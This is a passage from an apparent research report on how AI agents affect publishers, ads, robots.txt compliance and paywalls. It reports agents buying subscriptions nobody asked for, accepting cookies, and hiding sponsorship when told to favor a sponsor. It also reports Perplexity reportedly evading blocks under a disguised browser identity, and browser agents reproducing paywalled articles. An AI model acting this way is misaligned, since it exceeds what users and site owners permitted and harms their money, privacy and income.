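Today, this argument applies mainly to browser agents that pass for people. Fetchers don't load script-based ads, so they add no worthless impressions to the market, and verification companies filter out declared browser agents. An agent's visit can also be worth something, as the hotel bookings suggest. Integral Ad Science put invalid traffic of every kind at about 1.2% worldwide shortly before the 2026 World Cup, according to PPC Land. If advertisers failed to filter any of it, prices would fall by 1.2% under Hasan's formula. Other companies' figures differ by as much as a factor of ten, and no company can count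 traffic it fails to detect, but the effect is probably still small.

### What an ad can cost the user

The clearest cost to a user came on the copy of the Austrian newspaper's site, where one task was to look for a prize draw and enter it. The site advertised a chance to win a trip for two, open only to people who bought a subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought one in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. The researchers had put card details in the prompt, which gave the agents some grounds for paying, but nobody had asked for a subscription. When a paywall only blocked an article, the same models never subscribed and instead reported the headline or found something free. Nitu and colleagues conclude that agents spend money when the ad makes payment part of the task. Operator refused the prize-draw task.

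Agents also gave up their users' privacy by accepting cookies. When they could ignore the cookie notice, Claude and Gemini still clicked "Accept All" in all ten runs, while GPT-4o ignored it. When the notice blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in eight runs, and Claude and Gemini accepted in all ten. No agent opened the detailed settings, but all three refused a notice written in crudely manipulative language.

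Sponsored results are harder to judge, because an advertised product may well be the best one. They matter because agents often visit shops. HUMAN Security found that 85% of agents' requests in October 2026 went to product and search pages (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). A clear label on an ad seems to make agents less likely to choose the product. *AI agents penalise sponsored content*, a blog post by the company Findcraft, describes a study from Columbia and Yale in which a "sponsored" tag cut the chance of a product being chosen by 11–21%. An "overall pick" badge raised that chance from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A shop that wanted to steer agents would therefore do better with badges than with labeled ads.

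Agents may repeat an advertiser's words without the advertising label, so the user reads them as the assistant's advice. In the hotel experiment, Claude's answers repeated an average of 36% of ten phrases and details from the banner, such as its discount and champagne reception.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined ad disclosure in online tools that agents call directly instead of opening a web page. Of the roughly 100,000 open tool servers in the study, only 226 returned ads. An explicit sponsored label appeared on 9.3% of those ads, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. American and European disclosure rules are written for people who see an ad next to its label, but these tools send the label as text to a model, which can leave it out of the answer.

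Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment in which models told to favor a sponsor sometimes hid the sponsorship from users. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book with either a search engine or a chat agent, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. The chat agents' promotion strongly affected what people chose. Those agents were doing the selling themselves, which is a bigger breach of trust than repeating a banner found on someone else's page.

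Users can't always check by opening the page themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found a publisher that showed sponsored content to AI answer engines but not to human visitors or the dominant search crawler. The off-screen text in the newspaper experiment shows how easily a site could target a browser agent in a similar way.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each ad in a separate data field with the advertiser, why the ad was chosen and the link's real destination. The assistant's software could then show the label to the user regardless of what the model wrote. A browser agent could do the same only on pages whose code clearly marks the ads, and sites that profit from unlabeled ads have little reason to mark them.

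## How much income publishers lose when software reads for people

A publisher loses income when software reads an article for someone who would otherwise have opened it, but loses nothing if that person would never have visited. The best causal evidence on how often visits disappear concerns the AI summaries in Google's search results, not browsing agents. Agents can replace visits in the same way, because an assistant's answer, like a summary, can satisfy a reader without a visit. The size of the effect may differ, because people use agents for different tasks and an agent may open many pages for one question.

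### An experiment on AI summaries in search

AI Overviews are the summaries Google usually puts above its ordinary search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested what people do without them. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer, and each installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. For 396 participants, the extension did not change Google's results. For 374 others, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of both groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query.

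People were randomly assigned to see the summaries or not, so a general decline in web traffic can't explain a difference between the groups. Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw it made 0.37 unpaid clicks to outside websites per search, and people who didn't see it made 0.62, according to PPC Land, which covered the June 2026 revision of the paper. Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8%. With the summary, 73% of searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike.

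The 39.8% applies only to searches with a summary. Across all searches, the April draft reports an average of 0.52 clicks per search for people who had summaries and 0.64 for people who didn't, a drop of about a fifth. People with summaries didn't make up for the drop by searching more often. Clicks on Google's own ads didn't change measurably, although people clicked so few ads that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

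Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google Search at roughly 4 out of 5, and their ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were also similar. That weakens the argument that a better service justifies publishers' losses, although a survey after two weeks might not detect a few seconds saved on each search. Google has also argued that the remaining clicks are worth more, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how quickly they left it.

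The summaries reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, and mostly for searches that asked for information, where hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, though they had fewer of those searches to study. They didn't measure publishers' income.

Being cited in a summary does little to make up for lost clicks. Links inside the summaries produced about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied a different panel, whose members clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, which the summaries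 presumably didn't affect, and concluded that the summaries had substantially reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic.

### From summaries to assistants and agents

Of the conditions in the experiment, AI Mode is the most like using an assistant. Participants assigned to it clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed software to get around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

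Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied desktop browsing records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap doesn't measure how much traffic publishers lost, because many people ask ChatGPT for things they would never have looked for on a newspaper's site, such as help with a letter.

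A better test is whether people search less once they have ChatGPT. Households that began using it regularly searched slightly more at first, but 20 to 30 weeks later their searches were down by about 39% of the earlier average. But households choose when to start, so something else may have changed at the same time. Shi and colleagues therefore also looked at February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with households that had used Google's Gemini, existing ChatGPT users showed no detectable change in overall searching, though those who had searched relatively little before cut their searches by 36%. ChatGPT therefore replaces some searches for some people, but the evidence doesn't support a single replacement rate for everyone.

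Most published figures on browser agents count visits, which makes them little help in estimating lost income. HUMAN Security reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). Growth that fast mainly reflects how few agents there were to begin with. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which summarizes the same report, notes that agents were still a tiny percentage of AI-driven traffic. Cloudflare's count of all automated traffic doesn't help either, because it doesn't separate out agents (*terms.txt*, 2026).

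### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

The Rutgers and Wharton research that found a 7% loss of traffic suggests that blocking AI companies' programs does not win back readers, at least for large publishers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large news sites, 24 of which added a rule against AI crawlers to robots.txt at some point, mostly in 2023.

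They used difference-in-differences. For each site that blocked, they took the change in weekly visits since the week before the block and subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't blocked. If one newspaper's visits fell by 10% while the others' fell by 3%, the method would attribute a fall of about 7% to the block. This works only if visits to both groups would have followed the same trend without the blocks. Their visits had followed the same trend in the weeks before the blocks, and 19 of the 24 sites had changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time.

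The estimated 7% drop in visits covers the first six weeks after a publisher blocks crawlers and has a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. Some of the missing visits could have been made by the crawlers themselves, so Zhao and Berman repeated the test on a panel that records only people's browsing. The second estimate was about the same size, but its confidence interval included zero.

The loss was also no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and the news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no loss. The regional newspaper with the tram article would probably be among the smaller sites. The estimated loss for large publishers has also changed a good deal; it was 23% in an earlier version of the paper, according to PPC Land.

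Zhao and Berman think AI answers most likely mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit their sites. Six weeks seems quick for that effect. Blocking a training crawler doesn't remove a newspaper from a model already trained on its articles, though a rule that also stopped AI systems from fetching pages live could have worked faster. The data also end in May 2024, when assistants sent publishers few visitors, so they provide little evidence of what would happen now to a site that admitted crawlers but blocked agents browsing for readers.

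### Pages fetched for each visitor sent

Publishers often make their case with the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages an AI company's programs download for each visitor it sends back. Cloudflare, which sells bot controls, measures it across the sites it serves. Lee and Payne, in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, call the ratios of the large AI crawlers "fundamentally unfair" while announcing a dashboard for Cloudflare's bot-management customers. The newest monthly figures come from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), whose publisher sells search-optimization tools and took the numbers from Cloudflare's public tracker:

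| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Cloudflare counted no visitors at all from the French company Mistral between August and October.

The ratio of pages downloaded to visitors sent roughly measures what a publisher gets in return for serving these programs, not how many readers it has lost. If OpenAI downloads 782 pages and sends one visitor, that doesn't mean it has kept 781 people away, because Cloudflare counts everything a company's programs download, whatever the purpose. In October, 44% of requests from AI bots were for training, and only 3.9% came from programs acting on a user's request.

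The count of visitors is also unreliable. Cloudflare recognizes a referral by the Referer header, a line in which the browser names the page the reader came from. Cloudflare acknowledges in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that visits from Claude's app don't carry the header and that other companies' apps probably don't either. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled in October, largely because ChatGPT's links stopped sending the header. ChatGPT also tags its links, and on SEOmator's own site the number of tagged visits rose 48% from September to October, while the share with the header fell from about half to almost none.

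### What a fetch would have to cost

A publisher can get closer to its loss with a simple calculation. The break-even fee is the price per download at which the publisher ends up no worse off:

```
fee = v × r × n
```

Here *v* is the ad income from one human page view, *r* is the number of human page views lost per reader who gets an answer (the replacement rate), and *n* is the number of readers who get an answer from one download. The formula assumes that the download earns no ad income and costs nothing to serve.

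Suppose the regional newspaper earns $10 per 1,000 human page views, or one cent per view. This figure and the rates below are invented round numbers. If an assistant downloads the tram article for one reader, and this replaces half a visit on average, the newspaper needs a fee of half a cent to break even. If the assistant's company keeps the copy and answers 20 readers from it, replacing half a visit each time, the break-even fee is ten cents.

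| Replacement rate | Fee if one download serves 1 reader | Fee if it serves 20 readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.05 | 0.05 cents | 1 cent |
| 0.25 | 0.25 cents | 5 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.5 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 | 1 cent | 20 cents |

The newspaper's loss depends on the replacement rate. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 1 multiplies the fee by twenty. At a rate of zero, the newspaper has no loss to recover, however many readers share the copy.

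The search experiment gives a rough idea of what the rate might be. Each summary reduced clicks to outside websites by about 0.25, from 0.62 to 0.37. If an assistant's answer had the same effect and came from one article, the rate would be 0.25. If it drew equally on five articles, each publisher would lose 0.05 of a visit. The rate per page could also be 0.05 if a browser agent loads 20 pages where a person would have opened one, as platforms have told Pattison and colleagues it may.

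Other requests have a much higher rate. When a reader who was about to open the tram article asks an assistant to summarize it instead, the summary replaces nearly a whole visit. The newspaper can't tell from its log which kind of request it served or how many readers shared the copy, so it would set its price without knowing either *r* or *n*.

TollBit, the marketplace for paid access, counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 50 two quarters earlier, according to Digiday. For a rough estimate of the loss, suppose each visit is one page view and the newspaper has 31,000 human visits a month, worth $310, and 1,000 AI bot visits. If each bot visit served one reader, and each reader served this way made half a visit fewer on average, the newspaper would lose $5 a month. If each bot visit served 20 readers, it would lose $100, about a third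 of what it still earns.

The loss from these bots is probably nearer the low end, since many of their visits are to collect training data, not to answer a user's question. But Google can write its summaries from pages it collected for search, so the readers publishers lose to those summaries can be left out of an estimate based on AI bot visits.

### Visits that would never have happened

Defenders of agents argue that no person would have read much of what agents read. The experiment partly supports them. Even with the summary hidden, 54% of searches that would have triggered one ended without a click to an outside site, so in those cases publishers had no visit to lose. Similarly, when an agent checks thirty hotel sites for someone who would have looked at three, most of those sites lose nothing except perhaps a little server capacity.

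They also point out that publishers' income was under pressure before anyone used an agent. Zhao and Berman found a modest drop in visits to large news sites in early 2023. The drop came from people who used to go to the sites directly, while visits from search held steady until Google introduced its summaries in May 2024. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, a period that began months before ChatGPT existed. These figures measure visits, and ad income may have moved differently. Pattison and colleagues argue that large platforms had already captured the attention publishers used to sell, and that agents only displace those platforms.

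The earlier decline is a good reason not to blame AI for every lost visit. It doesn't explain the experiment's result, since both groups used the same web in the same weeks, but it makes the industry's own figures harder to interpret. A survey of premium publishers, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found a median year-on-year drop of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks of mid-2025. Chartbeat, an audience-measurement company, recorded search referrals down 60% at small publishers and 22% at large ones, according to DesignRush's *Publisher Traffic Falls 33% Globally as AI Overviews Reshape Search*. Neither source separates the effect of AI summaries from that of changes in Google's ranking or in readers' habits.

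Some evidence also suggests that the effect of summaries has eased. AdExchanger cites data from Semrush, a search-marketing company, in which 38% of searches with AI Overviews ended without a click in October 2025, down from over 45% in January. People may be getting used to the summaries and clicking past them, or Google may have started showing them for different kinds of searches.

### News sites, subscription sites and shops

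News sites funded by advertising have the most to lose. Many of their readers want a piece of information that an answer can supply completely, and summaries reduced clicks on this kind of search. Shi and colleagues also found that ad-funded sites' share of visits from ChatGPT was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of visits from Google. Social media probably accounts for some of that gap, because it is also ad-funded and people often reach it through Google.

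A subscription site loses little at first when an agent reads for someone who already pays, because the subscription fee doesn't depend on page views. But a reader who sees only summaries may stop noticing whose work it is and cancel. A more immediate problem is losing visits from people who haven't subscribed yet. If one visit in 5,000 led to a subscription worth $100 (again an invented figure), each visit would be worth two cents on top of the one cent from ads, and every break-even fee in the table would triple. Agarwal and Sen argue that a license fee may replace some ad income but not the chance to turn an occasional reader into a subscriber. However, assistants may bring subscription sites some new readers, since these sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

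For a shop, an agent's visit may be worth more than a person's. Adobe found that visits to American retailers from AI services rose 393% in the year to early 2026, and that these visitors were more likely to buy and spent more, according to Digital Applied (2026). Most of them were people following links, but an agent sent to buy something could be just as valuable. If a shop makes $5 on an order and one agent visit in 100 brings an order it wouldn't otherwise have had, the average visit is worth five cents, and the shop benefits from more agents. If the same customers would have bought anyway, the agents add no sales, and the shop loses the impulse purchases those customers would have made.

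## Whether agents now obey robots.txt and respect paywalls

A publisher that expects agents to cost it money can use robots.txt to ask them to stay away, or put its articles behind a paywall. In late 2026, some companies' agents honor the request and others don't. Anthropic's user-triggered fetcher reads robots.txt, OpenAI's doesn't, and xAI's looks like an ordinary browser to the site. A server-side paywall keeps agents out unless a subscriber has logged in, but a client-side paywall may let them through.

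### Which fetchers read the file

The best current evidence comes from two test websites that Chen and colleagues ran between September 15 and November 10, 2026. They put one site behind Cloudflare and served the other directly, to check whether Cloudflare affected the results. They then asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on the sites, using the APIs these companies sell to developers. Each URL contained a tag for the service they were asking, so they could trace a request to a company even when the program making it didn't identify itself.

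| Service | Name the fetcher gave | Requests per question (median) | Internet addresses used | Did it request robots.txt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | 47 | Yes, in the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | 235 | Never |
| xAI | An ordinary browser's | 6 | 7,774 | None that the researchers could trace |

Claude-User requests robots.txt less than a second before its first page and then relies on that copy for about an hour. If a publisher adds a rule against Claude-User, the rule may take up to an hour to have any effect.

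The result for xAI is less certain than the result for OpenAI. A site's robots.txt always has the same address, so the researchers couldn't add a tag to that address, and a request for the file from xAI's fetcher would have looked like one from any browser. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither company honors the file, which for xAI goes slightly beyond their evidence. This hardly matters to a publisher, because xAI gives the fetcher no name of its own, so only the rules for all unnamed programs could apply to it.

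A program that never reads robots.txt can't follow its rules, unless another of the company's crawlers reads them and passes them on. Both test sites allowed every crawler to open every page, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude-User would have obeyed a rule against it. The sites were also new, and the companies may treat established sites differently.

The researchers also typed questions into ten consumer apps by hand. One app clearly requested robots.txt before opening the page, and they traced no such request to five others. Of the remaining four, two gave unclear results and two never opened the page.

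Site owners can also ask programs to slow down. An overloaded server can refuse a request and add a line called Retry-After, which gives the number of seconds to wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues set a ten-second wait, and none of the three services waited and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one kind of error and didn't retry after another. Anthropic's never retried, which spares the server but leaves the page out of the answer. xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests. The web's technical standards don't require a program to wait, so none of the three broke a binding rule, but a small, overloaded site can't rely on Retry-After to reduce its traffic.

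### What the companies have promised

These results fit the companies' written policies. Anthropic promises that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, will follow robots.txt. OpenAI lets sites use the file to control its training and search crawlers, but says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" the file. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetcher, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Chen and colleagues found nothing on the subject in xAI's documentation.

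| Company | Program that visits for a user | Does the company promise to follow robots.txt? | Its reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | Owners should be able to control these visits |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | A user initiates the visit |
| Google | Several, including Google-Agent | No | A user requests the page |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | No | A user requests the page |
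| xAI | No published name | It doesn't say | None given |

Google's robots.txt exemption covers programs as different as one that reads a page aloud at a user's request and Google-Agent, which operates a browser on Google's machines to carry out tasks for its user. Google says its ordinary crawlers, such as Googlebot, always follow robots.txt when they crawl automatically.

Anthropic's promise covers the three bots. Anthropic refers readers to a separate page about the browsers it hosts for Claude, so the promise doesn't automatically extend to its browser agents. Anthropic also says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs on sites they crawl. It asks site owners not to rely on blocking its internet addresses, because a blocked bot can't read robots.txt.

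OpenAI's documentation used to present robots.txt as a control for all three of its main programs, but the company later rewrote the sentence to cover only its search and training crawlers. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* credits Pieter Serraris with spotting the change.

Tests from 2025 suggest that ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt, as promised. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared what AI companies said about their crawlers with what the crawlers did on websites the researchers controlled. Of the eight crawlers for which there was a result, seven obeyed robots.txt, including ChatGPT-User and the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The exception was Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Smaller operators seem to have been less careful. Liu and colleagues also found several AI apps that ignored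 the file, and Chen and colleagues cite other research from that year in which scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many site owners who have no rule against AI programs have therefore never decided whether to allow them. The robots.txt standard permits an agent to open such a site, but the agent should not treat the missing rule as the owner's agreement.

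### Visits to pages that publishers had closed

A test site with permissive rules can't show how often agents open pages they have been asked to avoid. The available counts come from TollBit, a marketplace that charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reported that the figure was 30% in the fourth quarter, and 42% for ChatGPT-User.

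In TollBit's European figures for the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had named it in robots.txt. Bytespider and You.com's YouBot did the same on nearly half of the sites that had named them. About 15% of all the AI page fetchers TollBit identified in Europe reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. This isn't evidence of improvement since the end of 2025, because the 30% figure from then included every kind of AI bot and wasn't limited to these European sites.

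TollBit has a commercial interest in reporting many bypasses. It also counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the company behind the request never promised to obey robots.txt. Some of the visits attributed to ChatGPT-User may come from impostors, since any program can use that name. Still, OpenAI has announced that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, and Chen and colleagues never saw it read the file, so TollBit's finding that it doesn't comply is unsurprising.

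Publishers that disallow every AI fetcher in robots.txt may put the company that obeys at a disadvantage. Search Engine Journal reports that more sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other AI fetcher, and that 26% of North American sites and 9% of European ones disallow Claude-User. If the regional newspaper disallows both, Anthropic has promised that Claude won't open the article on the tram line, but ChatGPT may open it anyway. The newspaper then loses a visitor that would have followed its rules, and a reader who wants an answer has a reason to switch to ChatGPT.

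### Whether a user's request justifies the visit

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity justify their exemptions in much the same way. They argue that a fetcher, like a browser, opens a page because a person has asked for something, whereas a crawler selects pages to download automatically. The argument works well when a reader pastes in the address of the tram article and asks for a summary, because the reader has chosen the page and could have opened it by hand.

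It works less well when the reader only asks what the tram line will cost, because the assistant then chooses which pages to open. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude in which a single question could trigger 10 to 40 downloads. The reader may never have heard of most of the sites. To a publisher, this resembles a very small crawl started by a reader's question.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a fetcher gives the page to software rather than to the person, which arguably brings it under robots.txt even when the person chose the page. The robots.txt standard doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't mention visits that a user triggers.

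The comparison with a browser becomes harder to defend if the company keeps the page. To test whether companies do this, the researchers asked a service about a code on a new page, which made it download the page. Then, from another account, they asked about a second code on the same page. That code had not appeared in the first answer, so if the service gave it correctly without contacting the website again, it must have used a stored copy.

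OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all did this in every trial with their developer APIs. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused pages across different people's accounts in every trial, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same person. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI downloaded the page again for each question.

So when a second reader asks ChatGPT about the tram line, the answer may come from a page that ChatGPT-User downloaded for the first. The first reader's request explains the download, but not why OpenAI should be able to keep the article and serve it to other people. That is closer to what a search index does, and OpenAI lets publishers refuse its search crawler in robots.txt. Sharing copies reduces the load on the newspaper's server, but a publisher that refused ChatGPT-User was probably worried about more than server load.

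Stored copies also delay corrections. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began using the new version after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could keep using the old one for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's fetcher had downloaded the new version, about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers still used the old one. The researchers suspect that the tool answers from its stored copy and uses the download to update that copy for the next question, but they couldn't inspect the system to confirm this.

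They found similar delays on public pages with a number that only goes up, such as the height of a blockchain. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind the true value, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Google's were almost always current.

Suppose the newspaper reports at noon that the tram line will cost $40 million and corrects this to $400 million ten minutes later. Someone who asks Claude that evening could still get $40 million, with no sign that the figure came from an old copy. The newspaper can't see the error either, because its server log doesn't record answers drawn from a stored copy.

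Websites have a standard way to limit the use of stored copies, a line called Cache-Control that the server sends with each page. One setting, "no-store", means the recipient should not keep the page. Chen and colleagues tested 19 settings and found that OpenAI and xAI reused pages in the same way under all of them. Anthropic did too until mid-October, when it began downloading the researchers' no-store pages again for every question. It was less consistent on other people's websites, where it answered from copies at least a day old for more than half of the no-store pages.

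A failed visit can also have lasting effects. The researchers made a page return an error, fixed it, and asked about the page again. Anthropic's service kept reporting that the page was broken and did not retry it during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. One of the errors was a 403 refusal, so a publisher that blocks Claude-User by mistake and quickly fixes the setting may stay out of Claude's answers for the rest of the day. Assistants probably also keep answering from articles after publishers have closed access to them, but the researchers didn't test that.

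### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Ignoring robots.txt is different from getting around a block, and Cloudflare accused Perplexity of both in August 2025. Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity's programs in robots.txt and set up filters to block them, but complained that Perplexity could still read their pages.

Cloudflare's test went as follows:

1. It bought new domain names and put websites on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and it had not made them public in any way that others could discover.
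2. It closed each site to all automated programs in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared programs with a filter.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the sites, and Perplexity answered in detail.

Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared programs, another program took over, presenting itself as Chrome on a Mac and using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked that program too, Perplexity gave a vaguer answer based on other websites.

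Cloudflare then gave ChatGPT the same test. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt, which barred it from the site, and stopped. Cloudflare next removed the rule and showed ChatGPT-User a block page instead, and it stopped again. No other program tried to visit the site afterward in either case.

Apart from the comparison with a human assistant, Perplexity's reply mostly disputed the source of the 3 to 6 million daily requests that Cloudflare had attributed to the disguised program. Perplexity said they really came from BrowserBase, which provides browsers for AI agents, and that its own use of BrowserBase was fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. If that is right, Perplexity made at most 1.5% of the requests. Perplexity also suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity.

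Nobody outside Cloudflare should have known about the test sites, so Perplexity's detailed answers about them are good evidence that it reached pages whose owner had refused it. The explanation about BrowserBase doesn't change this, because a visit Perplexity makes through another company's browser is still Perplexity's visit. The estimate of several million requests is less well supported. Cloudflare said only that it had recognized the program by combining machine learning with network signals, which isn't enough for an outsider to rule out a mix-up.

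The test also doesn't show that Perplexity was collecting pages in bulk, since Cloudflare had asked Perplexity about each site. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity never denied bypassing robots.txt and instead defended doing so.

That defense is a reason to disregard a file written for crawlers, but not much of a reason to return disguised as Chrome after a site has blocked the declared program. Perplexity also suggested that Cloudflare didn't understand how modern assistants work. Daring Fireball (2025) contrasted this with the result for ChatGPT, another modern assistant, which had stopped.

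OpenAI has since adopted Perplexity's position on robots.txt, but apparently not its approach to blocks. When Chen and colleagues' server refused a page with a 403 error in the fall of 2026, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User each made one request and stopped. The tag in the page's address would have revealed a second attempt under another name. xAI's fetcher sent several requests, but it does that for every page, so this isn't evidence of an attempt to get around the refusal. A newspaper that wants to keep ChatGPT-User out should therefore block it at the server, since a line in robots.txt probably won't be enough.

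### Browser agents and paywalls

Browser agents are harder to block by name, because many look like ordinary browsers to the website. In October 2025, two journalists at the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) asked OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which are browsers with built-in agents, for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. Both produced it, according to CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). The standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity responded that they couldn't open the article, because the magazine had blocked their crawlers.

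The magazine uses a client-side paywall, so the agents could read the text underneath the invitation to subscribe. National Geographic and The Philadelphia Inquirer use the same kind. Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal have server-side paywalls, where an agent needs a subscriber's login to get the whole article. What an agent can read therefore depends on the paywall and on whose account it is using:

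| Paywall | Nobody is logged in | A subscriber is logged in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client-side | Usually the full text, although the screen covers it | The full text |
| Server-side | Only what the publisher shows to everyone | The full text |

An agent working for a logged-in subscriber is using delegated access that the subscriber has paid for, but in the CJR test nobody had paid. Even the view that an agent should have the same access as its user doesn't clearly cover the CJR test, because a reader without a subscription has no right to the article to pass on to an agent.

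The magazine's invitation to subscribe makes it plain that the magazine wants to be paid. An agent that reports the full text goes against that wish, whether or not it had to bypass an access control. Technically, the agents didn't break anything, as a supporter of open access could point out. The magazine sent the article to a visitor who hadn't logged in, and the agents read what they received. The publisher can solve the problem by moving to a server-side paywall, but that would make its articles harder for search engines to read.

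CJR also asked what happens to subscriber-only articles after an agent reads them. OpenAI said it didn't train its models on pages people opened in Atlas unless they opted in, and that even then it wouldn't train on pages that had blocked its training crawler. But ChatGPT could remember "key details" from those pages, and the journalists found it unclear how much OpenAI was learning from articles its users had unlocked.

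Atlas seemed to avoid opening articles from publishers that were suing OpenAI, while Comet did not. This suggests that OpenAI could keep its agent away from particular publishers even when their servers couldn't tell the agent from a person.

Even when Atlas stayed off an article's page, it tried to answer using other sources. Asked to summarize an article from PCMag, whose owner was suing OpenAI, it pieced together an account from posts about the article, syndicated copies and quotations in other outlets. Asked about a New York Times article, it summarized reporting on the same subject from The Guardian, The Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press, three of which had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

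A publisher can therefore lose a reader's visit even when a refusal protects the text of its article. The New York Times kept its article out of the summary, but the reader got an answer without visiting its site, and that answer promoted the newspaper's competitors.

After CJR tested Atlas, OpenAI scheduled the browser to close on August 9, 2026, and moved its browsing features into a new ChatGPT desktop app, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). The new app may not treat publishers that are suing OpenAI the way Atlas did. CJR's paywall results are more likely to hold for the new app, because they depend mainly on what the publisher's server sends.

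## Whether a site can tell an agent from a person

A site must recognize an agent before it can block, charge or welcome it. Sites are fairly good at recognizing programs that identify themselves or run in a data center, but bad at recognizing an agent that works inside its user's own browser. Several companies are therefore developing a way for agents to sign their requests, though this helps only with agents whose operators want sites to recognize them.

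### What bot detection looks at

The simplest clue that a visitor is an agent is the name it declares. Google's hosted browser agent, for example, puts "Google-Agent" in its user-agent string. Anyone can copy that name, so a careful site also checks whether the request came from an address that Google publishes for its agents. It can also do a reverse lookup, which uses the internet's naming system to find the name that belongs to an address. Minutes of a July meeting at the IETF (2025) note that address checks work only if operators publish their addresses, and that reverse lookups have operational problems.

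Sites can also use scripts to read the browser's version, the operating system, the screen resolution and the installed fonts, a combination known as a fingerprint. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to recognize AI agents, distinguishes this from behavioral fingerprinting, which uses typing rhythm, mouse movement and navigation habits. The pace of requests is another clue. If these signals are inconclusive, a site can show a challenge such as a CAPTCHA.

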